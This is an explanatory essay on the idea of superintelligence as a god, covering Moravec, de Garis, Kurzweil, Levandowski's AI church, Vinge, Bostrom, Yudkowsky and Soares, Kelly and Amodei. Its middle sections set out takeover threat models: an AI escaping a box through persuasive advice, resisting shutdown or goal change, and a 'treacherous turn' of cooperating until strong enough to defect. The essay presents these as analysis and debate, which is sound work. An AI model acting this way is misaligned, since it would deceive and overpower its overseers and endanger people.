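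In Moravec's account, such minds could exchange memories and skills. Nobody could carry all the world's knowledge, so people would keep swapping their own abilities for better ones, and individuals would slowly merge into a "community mind". Dolphins, elephants and perhaps giant squid could join. This community would spread outwards from the Sun, turning lifeless matter into mind and combining with any others it met, until the whole universe might become "an extended thinking entity". A person who accepted Moravec's offer would therefore survive the surgery but gradually stop being a separate individual, which didn't seem to trouble him.

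### Resurrection and "god version 1.0"

Moravec also expected the dead to come back, in simulations. He told Platt that machines with enough processing power could trace atomic events backwards and recreate our civilisation, with everyone in it. Because they could do this many times, he thought we were probably living in a simulation. If machines simulate our history 999 times and it originally happened once, a person who can't tell the simulations from the original has a one in a thousand chance of living in the original.

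The functional comparison with a god is closest here. Machines that ran our world would have made it, would know the position of everything in it, and could change anything in it. They would still resemble Plato's craftsman more than the God of Aquinas. It is also doubtful that they could recover so much of the past, because light that left Earth 1,600 years ago is now 1,600 light years away and no machine could catch up with it.

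The most quoted version of the comparison is Platt's, not Moravec's. Platt wrote that a machine which loved humanity enough to re-create it was basically a god, and that people would build "god version 1.0", which would then make its own enhancements. Moravec, who had grown up Catholic and rebelled as a teenager, was more modest. He said he was a little less hard-core in his atheism than he used to be, and that his ideas about resurrection were not so different from those of early theologians. Augustine, for example, argued that God could raise a person whom a cannibal had eaten by finding and returning every particle, and Moravec's machines also bring people back by knowing where everything went.

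His books come closer to religious language. The prologue to *Mind Children* (1988) describes the future as "postbiological" or even "supernatural". *Robot* (1999) calls the machines progeny "built in our image and likeness", and advises people to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". The phrase from Genesis puts the machines' builders in God's role, as Good's line about the deus ex machina does, whereas Platt put the machine in that role.

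### Artilects

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who later led a project in Japan to build artificial brains, was much less confident that the machines would be kind. In 1989 he wrote about the "artilect", short for artificial intellect, which he also called an ultra intelligent machine, much as Good had. He expected one within a generation or two. An artilect would experiment on its own structure and keep the changes that worked, but it would need a standard for judging which ones did. De Garis argued that every mind must have a top level that nothing higher in it can judge, and that survival might be the only standard available there, as it is in biology. These experiments might also change the artilects' "moral circuits". People feel no qualms about killing mosquitoes and cattle, and de Garis saw no way to be sure that artilects would treat people any better.

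He nevertheless asked whether humanity might have a duty to begin this next phase of evolution, so that refusing would be a crime on a cosmic scale. He predicted a bitter, possibly military, conflict between "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects, and "Terras", who would want people to remain dominant on Earth. A lasting ban would need a world state, which he did not expect in time, and rival armies would keep funding the research. He considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to take the risk there, but noted that their artilects might come back.

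The 1989 paper presents this as a dilemma. By the time of *The Artilect War* (2005), whose subtitle calls the machines "godlike", de Garis had sided with the Cosmists, although he expected the war to kill billions. His support for the view is more troubling than Moravec's, because he accepts that people may lose everything and still thinks the machines might be worth it.

### The universe wakes up

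Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines and synthesisers, avoids the conflict by predicting that people will merge with the machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he divides history into six epochs. In the first four, information is held in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then technology. In the fifth, technology combines with human intelligence. In the sixth, "the universe wakes up" as this combined intelligence spreads through space and reorganises matter and energy for computation.

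Kurzweil himself makes the comparison with God. Monotheists describe God as having unlimited knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. He argues that evolution produces more of all these, so it moves towards God without ever arriving. Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* quotes a shorter version from Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, who said that for Kurzweil God doesn't exist "yet".

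The word "yet" is too strong if it refers to the God of classical theism, who is infinite. A quantity that doubles forever is still finite at every moment, so it never gets any closer to infinity. Kurzweil's evidence is also much better for some items on his list than for others. He has many charts showing that the price of computation has fallen, but nobody has a chart showing that love has increased.

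### A church for the machine

Levandowski, an engineer who co-founded Google's self-driving car programme, went further and registered a church, Way of the Future, in California in 2015. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) quotes its purpose as "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In practice this meant preparing people to share power. HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision* quotes the church's hope for a "peaceful and respectful transition" from people running the planet to people and machines running it together.

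Levandowski told Wired in 2017 that the machine would "effectively be a god". He asked what else one could call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, though he did not mean that it would make lightning or hurricanes. This comparison is functional, yet he built an institution for literal worship on it. Greater intelligence might be a reason to take a machine's advice, but it is not obviously a reason to pray to it, since people do not generally pray to those who are smarter than they are.

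The church hardly existed as an organisation. Valentino (2024) found in *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* that its tax filings showed no activities, assets, income or spending between 2015 and 2017. In February 2017 Google sued Uber, Levandowski's new employer, accusing him of taking files. On 16 May Uber threatened to dismiss him if he did not cooperate in the case, and the next day he drafted bylaws that made him the church's leader until he resigned or died. He dissolved the church at the end of 2020 and gave its $175,172 to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. By then a judge had sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets, but Donald Trump pardoned him before he served any of the sentence.

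In November 2023 Levandowski announced a revival of Way of the Future and said that a couple of thousand people had joined. A year later, apart from legal filings and press articles, Valentino could find only a Reddit group with 342 members and a weekly prayer. Its moderator declined an interview, writing that "it tells me not to speak to the press", and said that "it" did not mean a press team. *Anden i maskinen* (2026), an article in the Swedish magazine Fokus, still lists Way of the Future among the new movements that worship AI. Levandowski seems to be occupied with other work. Popa (2026), in *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski*, relays a Financial Times report that he is leading work on robotaxis, a market that Atoms denies entering.

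Way of the Future is poor evidence that many people want a machine god, but it does show what some of them might want from one. Levandowski promised that this time people would be able to talk to God "literally, and know that it's listening". Believers generally think God already listens, so he was offering a God that would also reply.

### Is the greatest mind the best outcome?

These different hopes rest on roughly the same argument: mind is what gives the universe value, so more mind is better, and the greatest possible mind would be the best outcome, with or without people. According to *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, was close to this view as a teenager, when he called pursuing it "the Interim Meaning of Life".

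The claim that mind has value is the most plausible part of this view. In a universe of nothing but rock, nothing would ever go well or badly for anyone. But this supports the value of experience, which lets beings enjoy things and mind losing them. A universe with intelligence but no experience would be much like the one with only rock. When the question of whether robots would be conscious came up with Platt, Moravec answered that if a robot seems conscious and claims to be, nobody can prove that it isn't. That is a fair reason to treat the robot politely, but it is not enough to justify leaving it everything, as Moravec wants to do.

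The mathematician Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that conscious understanding cannot consist of running a program, which would mean that such a robot is not conscious. If he is right, Moravec's surgeon kills every patient, and the thinking universe contains no conscious beings. This probably helps explain why Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas in an essay for The New York Review of Books. Few computer scientists accept Penrose's theory of consciousness, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The objection holds as long as some very capable machines might have no experiences and we might be unable to tell which.

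The claim that "more mind is better" is weaker, even for conscious minds. It can mean cleverer minds or more of them, and neither guarantees lives worth living, since even a brilliant person can be wretched. Moravec's robots survive by "causing their way of thinking to be more pervasive", and that kind of competition favours whatever spreads, whether or not it is happy, curious or kind. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes one possible result, a society of technological marvels with nobody there to benefit, as a "Disneyland without children".

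Adding minds is also different from replacing them. If a doctor painlessly killed a patient and created a happier person in the patient's place, total happiness would rise, but nearly everyone would still call it murder.

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had left Nazi Germany as a boy, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who wished nobody harm, but his argument does contain the idea that a superior kind of being has a better claim to the future than the people already here.

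Moravec replied that the robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But parents die of old age, and their children don't normally hasten their deaths. People also decide whether to have children. Moravec thought they would decide about robots in the same way, one purchase at a time, first a machine that cleans, then one that learns, then one that says it is conscious. Buying a cleaning robot is hardly consent to everything that follows, though. When Platt asked about people who did not want this kind of progress, Moravec said they would "get used to it", and compared advocates like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. If nobody can stop this progress, it makes little sense to say that people chose it.

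These objections do not rule out a narrower conclusion. If humanity will die out some day anyway, it would be better to leave conscious successors who live well than to leave nothing. Many people who dislike Moravec's picture could accept this. But it gives no reason to hurry, or to prefer successors who replace us to successors who live alongside us.

### Why successors would care about us

Nearly everything that Moravec offered to living people, from the preserve to the resurrection, depends on the machines' goodwill. In one of his 1978 essays, he wrote that the machine society can, and for its own benefit "probably should", take along everything we consider important. In the other, he wrote that it "will certainly" do so, but he gave no new argument for the stronger wording.

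By 1995 he also argued that the machines would be interested in us as their past, just as we are interested in the origins of life, and that preserving us would take very few of their resources. But that kind of interest is compatible with almost any treatment of us. Biologists are fascinated by bacteria, yet they kill them whenever they sterilise their equipment. Machines curious about how people lived might also be content with the records. And a machine that cared nothing for people would have no reason to spend even a few resources on preserving them.

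Levandowski's church relied on its god being grateful to the people who built it. Wendland (2022), in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a talk at a German Catholic congress, explains that the founders meant to worship their deity while making clear that they had created it and expected something in return. Usually, worshippers believe that the god created them. But knowing who built it would not make a machine grateful unless its builders had also made it inclined to feel gratitude.

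Moravec's best reason was that if people make the first machines and give them human values, the machines' descendants may inherit those values, as children keep some of their parents'. De Garis's worry about self-modification applies directly to this. Competition in space would put pressure on any value that disadvantaged the machines holding it, and caring for a slow, resource-hungry species on a useful planet would disadvantage them. High intelligence would not restore that care if the orthogonality thesis is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

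Moravec partly conceded the point. When Platt objected that Moravec's automated economy needed a second set of rules to catch the robots that broke the first, Moravec agreed that it was unstable. He said that everything would depend on how people made the machines, and that writing the laws to control them would be the most important thing humanity ever did. His position differs from the view that a greater mind would be welcome simply because it was greater.

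## The view that superintelligence would have a god's power without a god's goodness

People who fear superintelligence mostly agree with Moravec about how powerful it would be, but disagree with him about whether it would care what happened to anyone. Few of them believe in God, and when they compare the machine to a god they usually mean only that people could not resist it. Vernor Vinge gave an early version of this warning in 1993, and Nick Bostrom later turned it into a step-by-step argument. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it more bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some people who accept much of the argument still hope for a machine that would use the same power to protect us.

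### Vinge's benevolent gods

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good hoped to keep the machine under control, and Vinge considered two ways to do this.

One proposal was to lock up a superintelligence and let it communicate only with its keepers. Vinge asks readers to imagine being prisoners whose captors think a million times more slowly than they do. In about five minutes of the captors' time, a prisoner would have ten years to think, and could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Captors who ignored all advice might be safe, but they would have little reason to keep the machine, since people would build it for its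 advice.

The other way was to build rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able, so competition would favour machines without them. The strength of this argument depends on how much ability the rules would take away, and he gave no estimate.

Vinge still called Asimov's dream a wonderful one. If the rules worked, a person could have a willing slave with a thousand times the person's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9 per cent of its time left over. The universe would be full of "benevolent gods", and he added that he might wish to become one. Elsewhere in the essay he imagined people who chose to stay as they were and who at least appeared to be the masters of "godlike slaves". The God of classical theism could not be anyone's slave, so "godlike" here refers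 only to ability.

Vinge thought that without such rules, human extinction was possible and might not be the scariest outcome. The new minds might still want components with roughly human abilities, and some of these might be very like people, except for a single-minded devotion to their task that would put a person in a mental hospital. He took some comfort from a rule he remembered Good proposing: we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say how the superior benefits.

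Vinge's essay ends with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that mind becomes God once it has "passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". Vinge quotes the words correctly, but Horgan's *Scientific Rebel Freeman Dyson Dies* shows that they come from a passage in Dyson's 1988 book *Infinite in All Directions* about a distant future in which mind has spread through the whole universe, not about computers. Dyson did not expect artificial intelligence to replace organic intelligence soon, and he imagined genetic engineers growing spacecraft about as big and as clever as a chicken. An extract in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Freeman Dyson on Theosis* compares our chance of understanding this future mind with a monarch butterfly's chance of understanding us.

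Dyson's God is also much friendlier than Vinge's machines. In *Infinite in All Directions*, God "learns and grows as the universe unfolds" and is neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. People may grow too or be left behind. Dyson repeated the remark when he accepted the Templeton Prize. The John Templeton Foundation's *Was the Universe Designed to Be as Interesting as Possible?* quotes him as adding that atoms, humans and God may have minds that differ only in degree.

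Dyson's definition requires a god to be incomprehensible but not good, so it would also cover a mind that wanted us dead. The omission suited Vinge, who had just concluded that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil". He thought that frame assumed separate, unchanging minds with slow connections between them, whereas the new minds would copy themselves and merge. His conclusion seems too quick, because a killing would be just as bad for the victim even if merging made it hard to say which machine was to blame.

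### From a lead to a catastrophe

The later argument needs fewer guesses about what the new minds would be like. Put together from several works, it goes roughly like this:

1. The first superintelligence may get so far ahead that no rival can stop it.
2. It could then keep rivals from arising and settle the world's future alone.
3. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to resist changes to that goal.
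4. High intelligence does not make a goal good.
5. People do not know how to give a superintelligence a good goal reliably.

The third and fourth steps are mainly conceptual. They concern what it means to have a goal and to be good at reaching it, so a philosopher can assess them without seeing a machine. The other steps are empirical. According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned machine would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These are also empirical, so even a perfect defence of the conceptual steps would not settle them.

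Bostrom calls the lead in the first step a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that how large the lead must be depends on the opposition. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and ruling the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

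The size of the lead depends largely on how fast capabilities grow. Suppose that two projects are six months apart. The leader is 64 times ahead if capabilities double every month, but only about 1.2 times ahead if they double every two years, in which case the other project might catch up or find allies. This step therefore relies heavily on Good's intelligence explosion and is open to the same doubts.

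An actor with such a lead also might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom discusses this case in *Superintelligence* and argues that a machine might have fewer reasons for restraint. Human leaders worry that their plans will fail or that their subordinates will disobey, and most people value further gains less as they acquire more. A machine whose goal was to have as much as possible of something might value each gain as much as the last.

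A machine that did use its lead might become a singleton, as Good's oracle would have been, but the United Nations would not be in charge of it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) also counts a democratic world republic as one. Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human groups have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. This trend is weak evidence, because large empires have often broken up. Bostrom also notes that better cryptography could make some singletons harder to form. The catastrophe could happen without a singleton if several superintelligences bargained with one another, divided the world among themselves and left people out.

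### Digits of pi and 32 paperclips

The third step, that harmless goals can be dangerous, is the least intuitive. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to acquire matter and energy. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its goal to gardening, because it would then calculate fewer digits. People could threaten the machine, and they are made of matter that it could use. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means.

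Giving a superintelligence a modest goal may not make it much safer. Bostrom's example is a machine that must make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them to be more certain of the number, and then check its counting. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the machine and it has nothing more useful to do, it will go on checking and gathering resources for more checks.

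Some goals don't fit the pattern. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* mentions agents that are easy to satisfy and agents that care only about the near future. Bostrom also gives cases in which an agent would willingly change its goals. It might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it, or save memory by dropping a part of its goal that almost never matters. People do something similar when they decide to have a child, knowing they will come to value the child in a way they don't yet. The argument therefore supports only a tendency, and how strongly a real machine would show it depends on whether the machine has lasting goals.

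Instrumental convergence also makes good behaviour weak evidence of good goals. A machine with bad goals would have a reason to cooperate while it was too weak to defeat people, and to turn against them once it was strong enough, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize the last step most, the difficulty of giving a machine the goals people intend. Developers train an AI system by rewarding certain behaviour, and the system may end up with a goal that only coincided with the reward during training. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food and so produced descendants who sweeten their drinks with sucralose, which has almost no energy. An observer who knew only what evolution had selected for would have been unlikely to predict that.

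Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, reports Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. On the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* describes the most likely result as a machine that consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. The same page explains that Yudkowsky and Soares mean the book's title as a warning, like one shouted to a friend who is about to drink poison, and not as a claim of complete certainty.

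The sucralose example shows that this kind of failure can happen. It is weaker evidence that the failure will happen nearly every time, because developers can, at least to some extent, inspect their systems, test them in advance, and stop and start again. None of this was possible when our ancestors' brains evolved.

### Would a better mind find better goals?

The fourth step is the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as independent, like the axes of a graph ("orthogonal" means at right angles). A highly intelligent system could therefore have any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

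Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports this view with a thought experiment. Suppose rich aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to do useful science and eat lunch along the way. A machine that simply wanted paperclips could reason in the same way without the payment. The weak form of the thesis is only that such a machine is possible. The strong form is that the machine also need not be twisted or defective in any way, so wanting paperclips is no harder for a mind than working out how to make them.

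Under the thesis, a superintelligence could also be kind. Arbital treats the thesis as a premise for the claims that people could build a nice AI and that, if they failed, the AI would not decide to be nice by itself.

The main objection is that a sufficiently good reasoner would discover what is right and then do it. If a machine can discover truths of mathematics, which nobody can see or touch, it might be able to discover moral truths too. The philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, makes a version of this objection in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). He argues that a full superintelligence would have to understand other minds from the inside, much as people with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own skin when they watch somebody touch another person. A mind that felt everyone's pain would have much the same reason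 to stop your pain as you do. On this view, a machine that turned people into paperclips would lack important knowledge of what it is like to be them.

*the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on LessWrong, starts from a character the philosopher Derek Parfit invented, a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those on Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The post argues that he would drop this preference if he were fully rational, and that a rational machine would likewise see that the distinction between itself and others is arbitrary. A reader replied that the man would get more of what he already wants, a pleasant life, by caring about Tuesdays, whereas a selfish machine would get nothing it already wants by caring about other people.

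Bostrom answers that the thesis can survive even if there are moral truths. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know that killing is wrong and have no desire that would lead it to act on that knowledge. Bostrom does not rely on Hume, though. Even if moral beliefs provide some motivation by themselves, a stronger desire could outweigh them, as happens in people who knowingly do wrong. And if understanding morality properly takes some further faculty, a machine could lack that faculty and still plan extremely well. This last point is also a reply to Pearce, because a machine that could not feel pain might fall short of full understanding and still be able to design a virus.

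Some philosophers prefer a richer definition of rationality, under which nobody with monstrous aims counts as fully rational. Arbital replies that the machine could do the same things under either definition.

Christian theology has an example of great intelligence without goodness. Aquinas held that the fallen angels kept their natural knowledge, which is far greater than ours, and remained wicked. Anyone who believes in the devil as Aquinas described him already accepts that a created mind could be much cleverer than people and hate them. On this view, goodness is inseparable from knowledge only in God, whose attributes are all one thing, and nobody proposes to build a machine with that property.

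The orthogonality thesis seems right as a claim about possibility. *General purpose intelligence*, a paper defending it, sensibly aims only to make people who expect a clever machine to find the right morality argue for this instead of assuming it. But the thesis leaves open how likely each goal is. Developers train language models on human writing instead of picking goals at random, and a good deal of that writing is about how to treat people. This training might make decent goals more likely, or it might only make the models good at talking about them.

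### Much stronger is strong enough

Yudkowsky has no sympathy for religion. He told Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that humanity should just say "Oops" about it and move on. In Time in 2023, he wrote that a superhuman AI would defeat us, and he compared the conflict to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program, the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first, and Australopithecus fighting modern humans, all contests that the stronger side wins easily without being a god.

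Critics still accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of believing in a god. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* complains that they assume intelligence translates into "omnipotent control". They do not need that assumption, and their book addresses the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics, according to *Resources for Chapter 6* on its website. The chapter's title, "We'd Lose", refers to a contest between two sides, which a superintelligence could win even with limited power.

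A comment on another LessWrong post, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, points out that one can believe there are things no machine could ever know or do and still believe there is a great deal of room above the human level, enough for a machine that could match the output of ten trillion unusually smart people. The investor Ian Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI" blurs this distinction by suggesting unlimited power, when the argument needs only an opponent that people can't beat. Reason's critic makes a better point, that markets, societies and ecosystems react to interference in ways that are hard to predict. That affects how large the machine's advantage would be, which matters a great deal even if no one claims the machine would be omnipotent.

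Of the gods described earlier, John Stuart Mill's comes closest to this machine, though the warning takes away even its limited benevolence.

### The guardian

Some of the same writers have hoped that a superintelligence could be benevolent as well as powerful. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom describes a friendly superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice. It might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave people to run their own lives. Its main benefit would be solving problems that rivals cannot solve themselves, such as arms races.

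Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a vivid case for such a machine in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is the god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice their children, and Alexander uses the name for competition that forces everyone to give up things they value. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so together they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches the filter off then earns $999 while the others earn $699, so others start doing the same. Once 400 have switched off, they earn $600 each, less than when everyone cooperated, and the farmers who kept their filters earn $300. Each farmer still gains $299 by switching off, whatever the rest do, so more of them switch off until they all earn nothing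 again.

Alexander thought that much of history worked like this and that sufficiently advanced competition would eventually destroy art, love and even consciousness. His remedy was to replace the blind forces of nature and competition with a superintelligence, "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He wrote that he lacked the hubris "not to try to kill God", where "God" meant those blind forces.

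An inspector could protect the lake without a gardener by fining each polluter $300 a month, which would make it unprofitable for them to switch off their filters. Alexander answers that the governments that employ inspectors also compete with one another, so only something above all of them could end the process for good. That is a real difficulty, but countries have sometimes limited their competition by treaty, and they can withdraw from a treaty. A guardian that nobody could overrule would be much harder to correct. Bostrom makes this point against his own proposal. When one state goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene and better-run societies can serve as models, whereas with a bad singleton "all the eggs are in one basket", and it might last forever.

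Reliably building the guardian would also require knowing how to give a superintelligence good goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider an unsolved problem. Anyone who tried and failed would have built the kind of superintelligence they warn about.

Even if somebody built a benevolent superintelligence, people might have very little left to decide. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay against building superintelligence, warns that people will "lose (or cede) control", and accepting a welcome guardian would mean ceding it. Yudkowsky worried about this long before his 2025 book. His *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which kindly superintelligent Minds run a rich and peaceful society. He objected that the Minds make the humans into minor characters, since a Mind could do better at anything important that a person does. This was one of his reasons for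 wanting the first superintelligence to be a very powerful process rather than a person.

In *Free to Optimize* (2009) he distinguished two ways such a process might help. It might step into each person's life whenever it saw an improvement, but then people would no longer be steering their own futures, even if every intervention did them good. Or it might change the background rules once, for example so that nobody could be killed against their will, and leave people to plan around the new rules as they now plan around gravity. He preferred the second. When Horgan asked what he would do as king of the world, he began with a test of character based on whether a person who gains power thinks first of passing laws or of repealing them.

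Fixed rules answer much of the complaint. A climber on a mountain where falls are never fatal still has to choose a route and can still fail to reach the top. But the philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that the slave of a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. On this account, a guardian that could rewrite the rules would be such a master, even if it never used that power. If it could not rewrite them, people would live permanently under the choices of whoever wrote them.

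Yudkowsky had tried to avoid this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The machine would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", instead of obeying its programmers. One of his stated aims was to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. The proposal is generous, but people would live under the machine's estimate of what they would want, and they could not change its decisions by saying what they actually wanted unless the design also let them overrule it.

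## The view that intelligence alone gives limited power

Moravec's hopes and Yudkowsky's fears both depend on a machine that can use superior thinking to achieve almost any result. Other writers accept that machines may become cleverer than people but doubt that so much power would follow. In Genesis, God creates light by saying "let there be light", but a machine would have to order parts, run experiments and get people to cooperate, and greater intelligence speeds up only some of this work. These writers disagree about how much difference intelligence makes. Some expect it to defeat most diseases within a decade, while others expect its effects to take several decades.

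### Kelly's five assumptions

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, listed five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI will take over and answered each with what he called a heresy.

| Assumption | Kelly's answer |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
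| We will make AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI won't be either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how closely other materials can imitate human thought |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one of the things that progress needs |

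Kelly supports the first answer by asking how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than us at most other things. He expects artificial minds to be similarly uneven. They would exceed us in many respects, but no single one would exceed us in every respect.

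Even if intelligence has many dimensions, some minds can still be ranked above others. Suppose we score minds out of ten for memory and planning. A mind with scores of 3 and 8 is neither above nor below one with 8 and 3, but a mind that scores 9 on both is above either of them. Kelly argues that no mind could score 9 on both, because engineers always face trade-offs and a tool that does everything does nothing very well. But these trade-offs apply to designs with the same resources. A modern phone takes better photographs than an early digital camera and calculates faster than an early calculator. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a data centre can use millions of times as much power.

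Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* also found Kelly's case unconvincing. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* keeps the best part of it, denying that general intelligence reduces to a single number, but argues that a system could still have outstanding general intelligence while failing at tasks that look easy. On this account, a foolish mistake or a brilliant test result does not prove how capable a machine is at other tasks.

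Kelly's prediction that no AI would be general-purpose looks much weaker now that a single language model can write programs, translate novels and prove theorems. In his third answer, Kelly points out that people can make a human in nine months, which resembles Bowden's remark to Good about making human brains by the usual method. This is a reason not to build an exact imitation of a person. But a machine could think quite differently and still be powerful, and Kelly considers that difference AI's chief asset.

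He also argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had already reached the maximum intelligence, because our brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on whatever food our ancestors could find. Even if intelligence has a limit, it could be far above the human level, just as the speed of light is far above a runner's speed.

The fifth answer is the strongest. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the published biology, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science considerably and puts the chance of a runaway superintelligence above zero, but he denies that any AI will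 be "an instant god solving major problems in a flash".

### What more intelligence buys

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of this view but still expects AI to produce enormous results. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could do in five to ten years.

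His answer borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains very little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking in the same way about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more of it would add when everything else stays the same. His essay lists five things that can run short:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments cannot begin until an earlier one has finished.
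- Data may be missing. Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that extra intelligence barely improves predictions.
- People set limits through laws, habits and governments, and a well-behaved AI would respect many of these.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, however clever its designer.

Amodei nevertheless thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. Much of his evidence is historical. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of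 bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that a useful idea can go unnoticed for decades, but weaker evidence of how many such ideas remain undiscovered, because historians remember the curiosities that turned out to be useful. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have had thousands of other curiosities to choose from and would still have needed experiments to find out which mattered. Repeated success may also be partly due to the money and equipment that a first success attracts.

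### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose developing a new drug takes ten years, half spent thinking and half waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. If a machine makes the thinking a thousand times faster, those five years of thinking shrink to less than two days. The waiting still takes five years, so the whole project goes slightly less than twice as fast.

Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

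speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that the machine can speed up, and s is how many times faster it makes that work.

| Share that speeds up | Whole project if that share goes 10 times faster | Whole project if it goes 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 9.9 times faster |
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 91 times faster |
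| 100% | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster |

In the top row, making the machine a hundred times better hardly changes anything, while in the last column, removing the final 1 per cent of slow work makes the project eleven times faster again. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* draws on the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones for a similar point, that automating most research tasks has very different effects on growth from automating all of them. This partly explains how sensible people can expect either a modest improvement or an explosion from the same machine, since they may disagree only about the last few per cent of the work.

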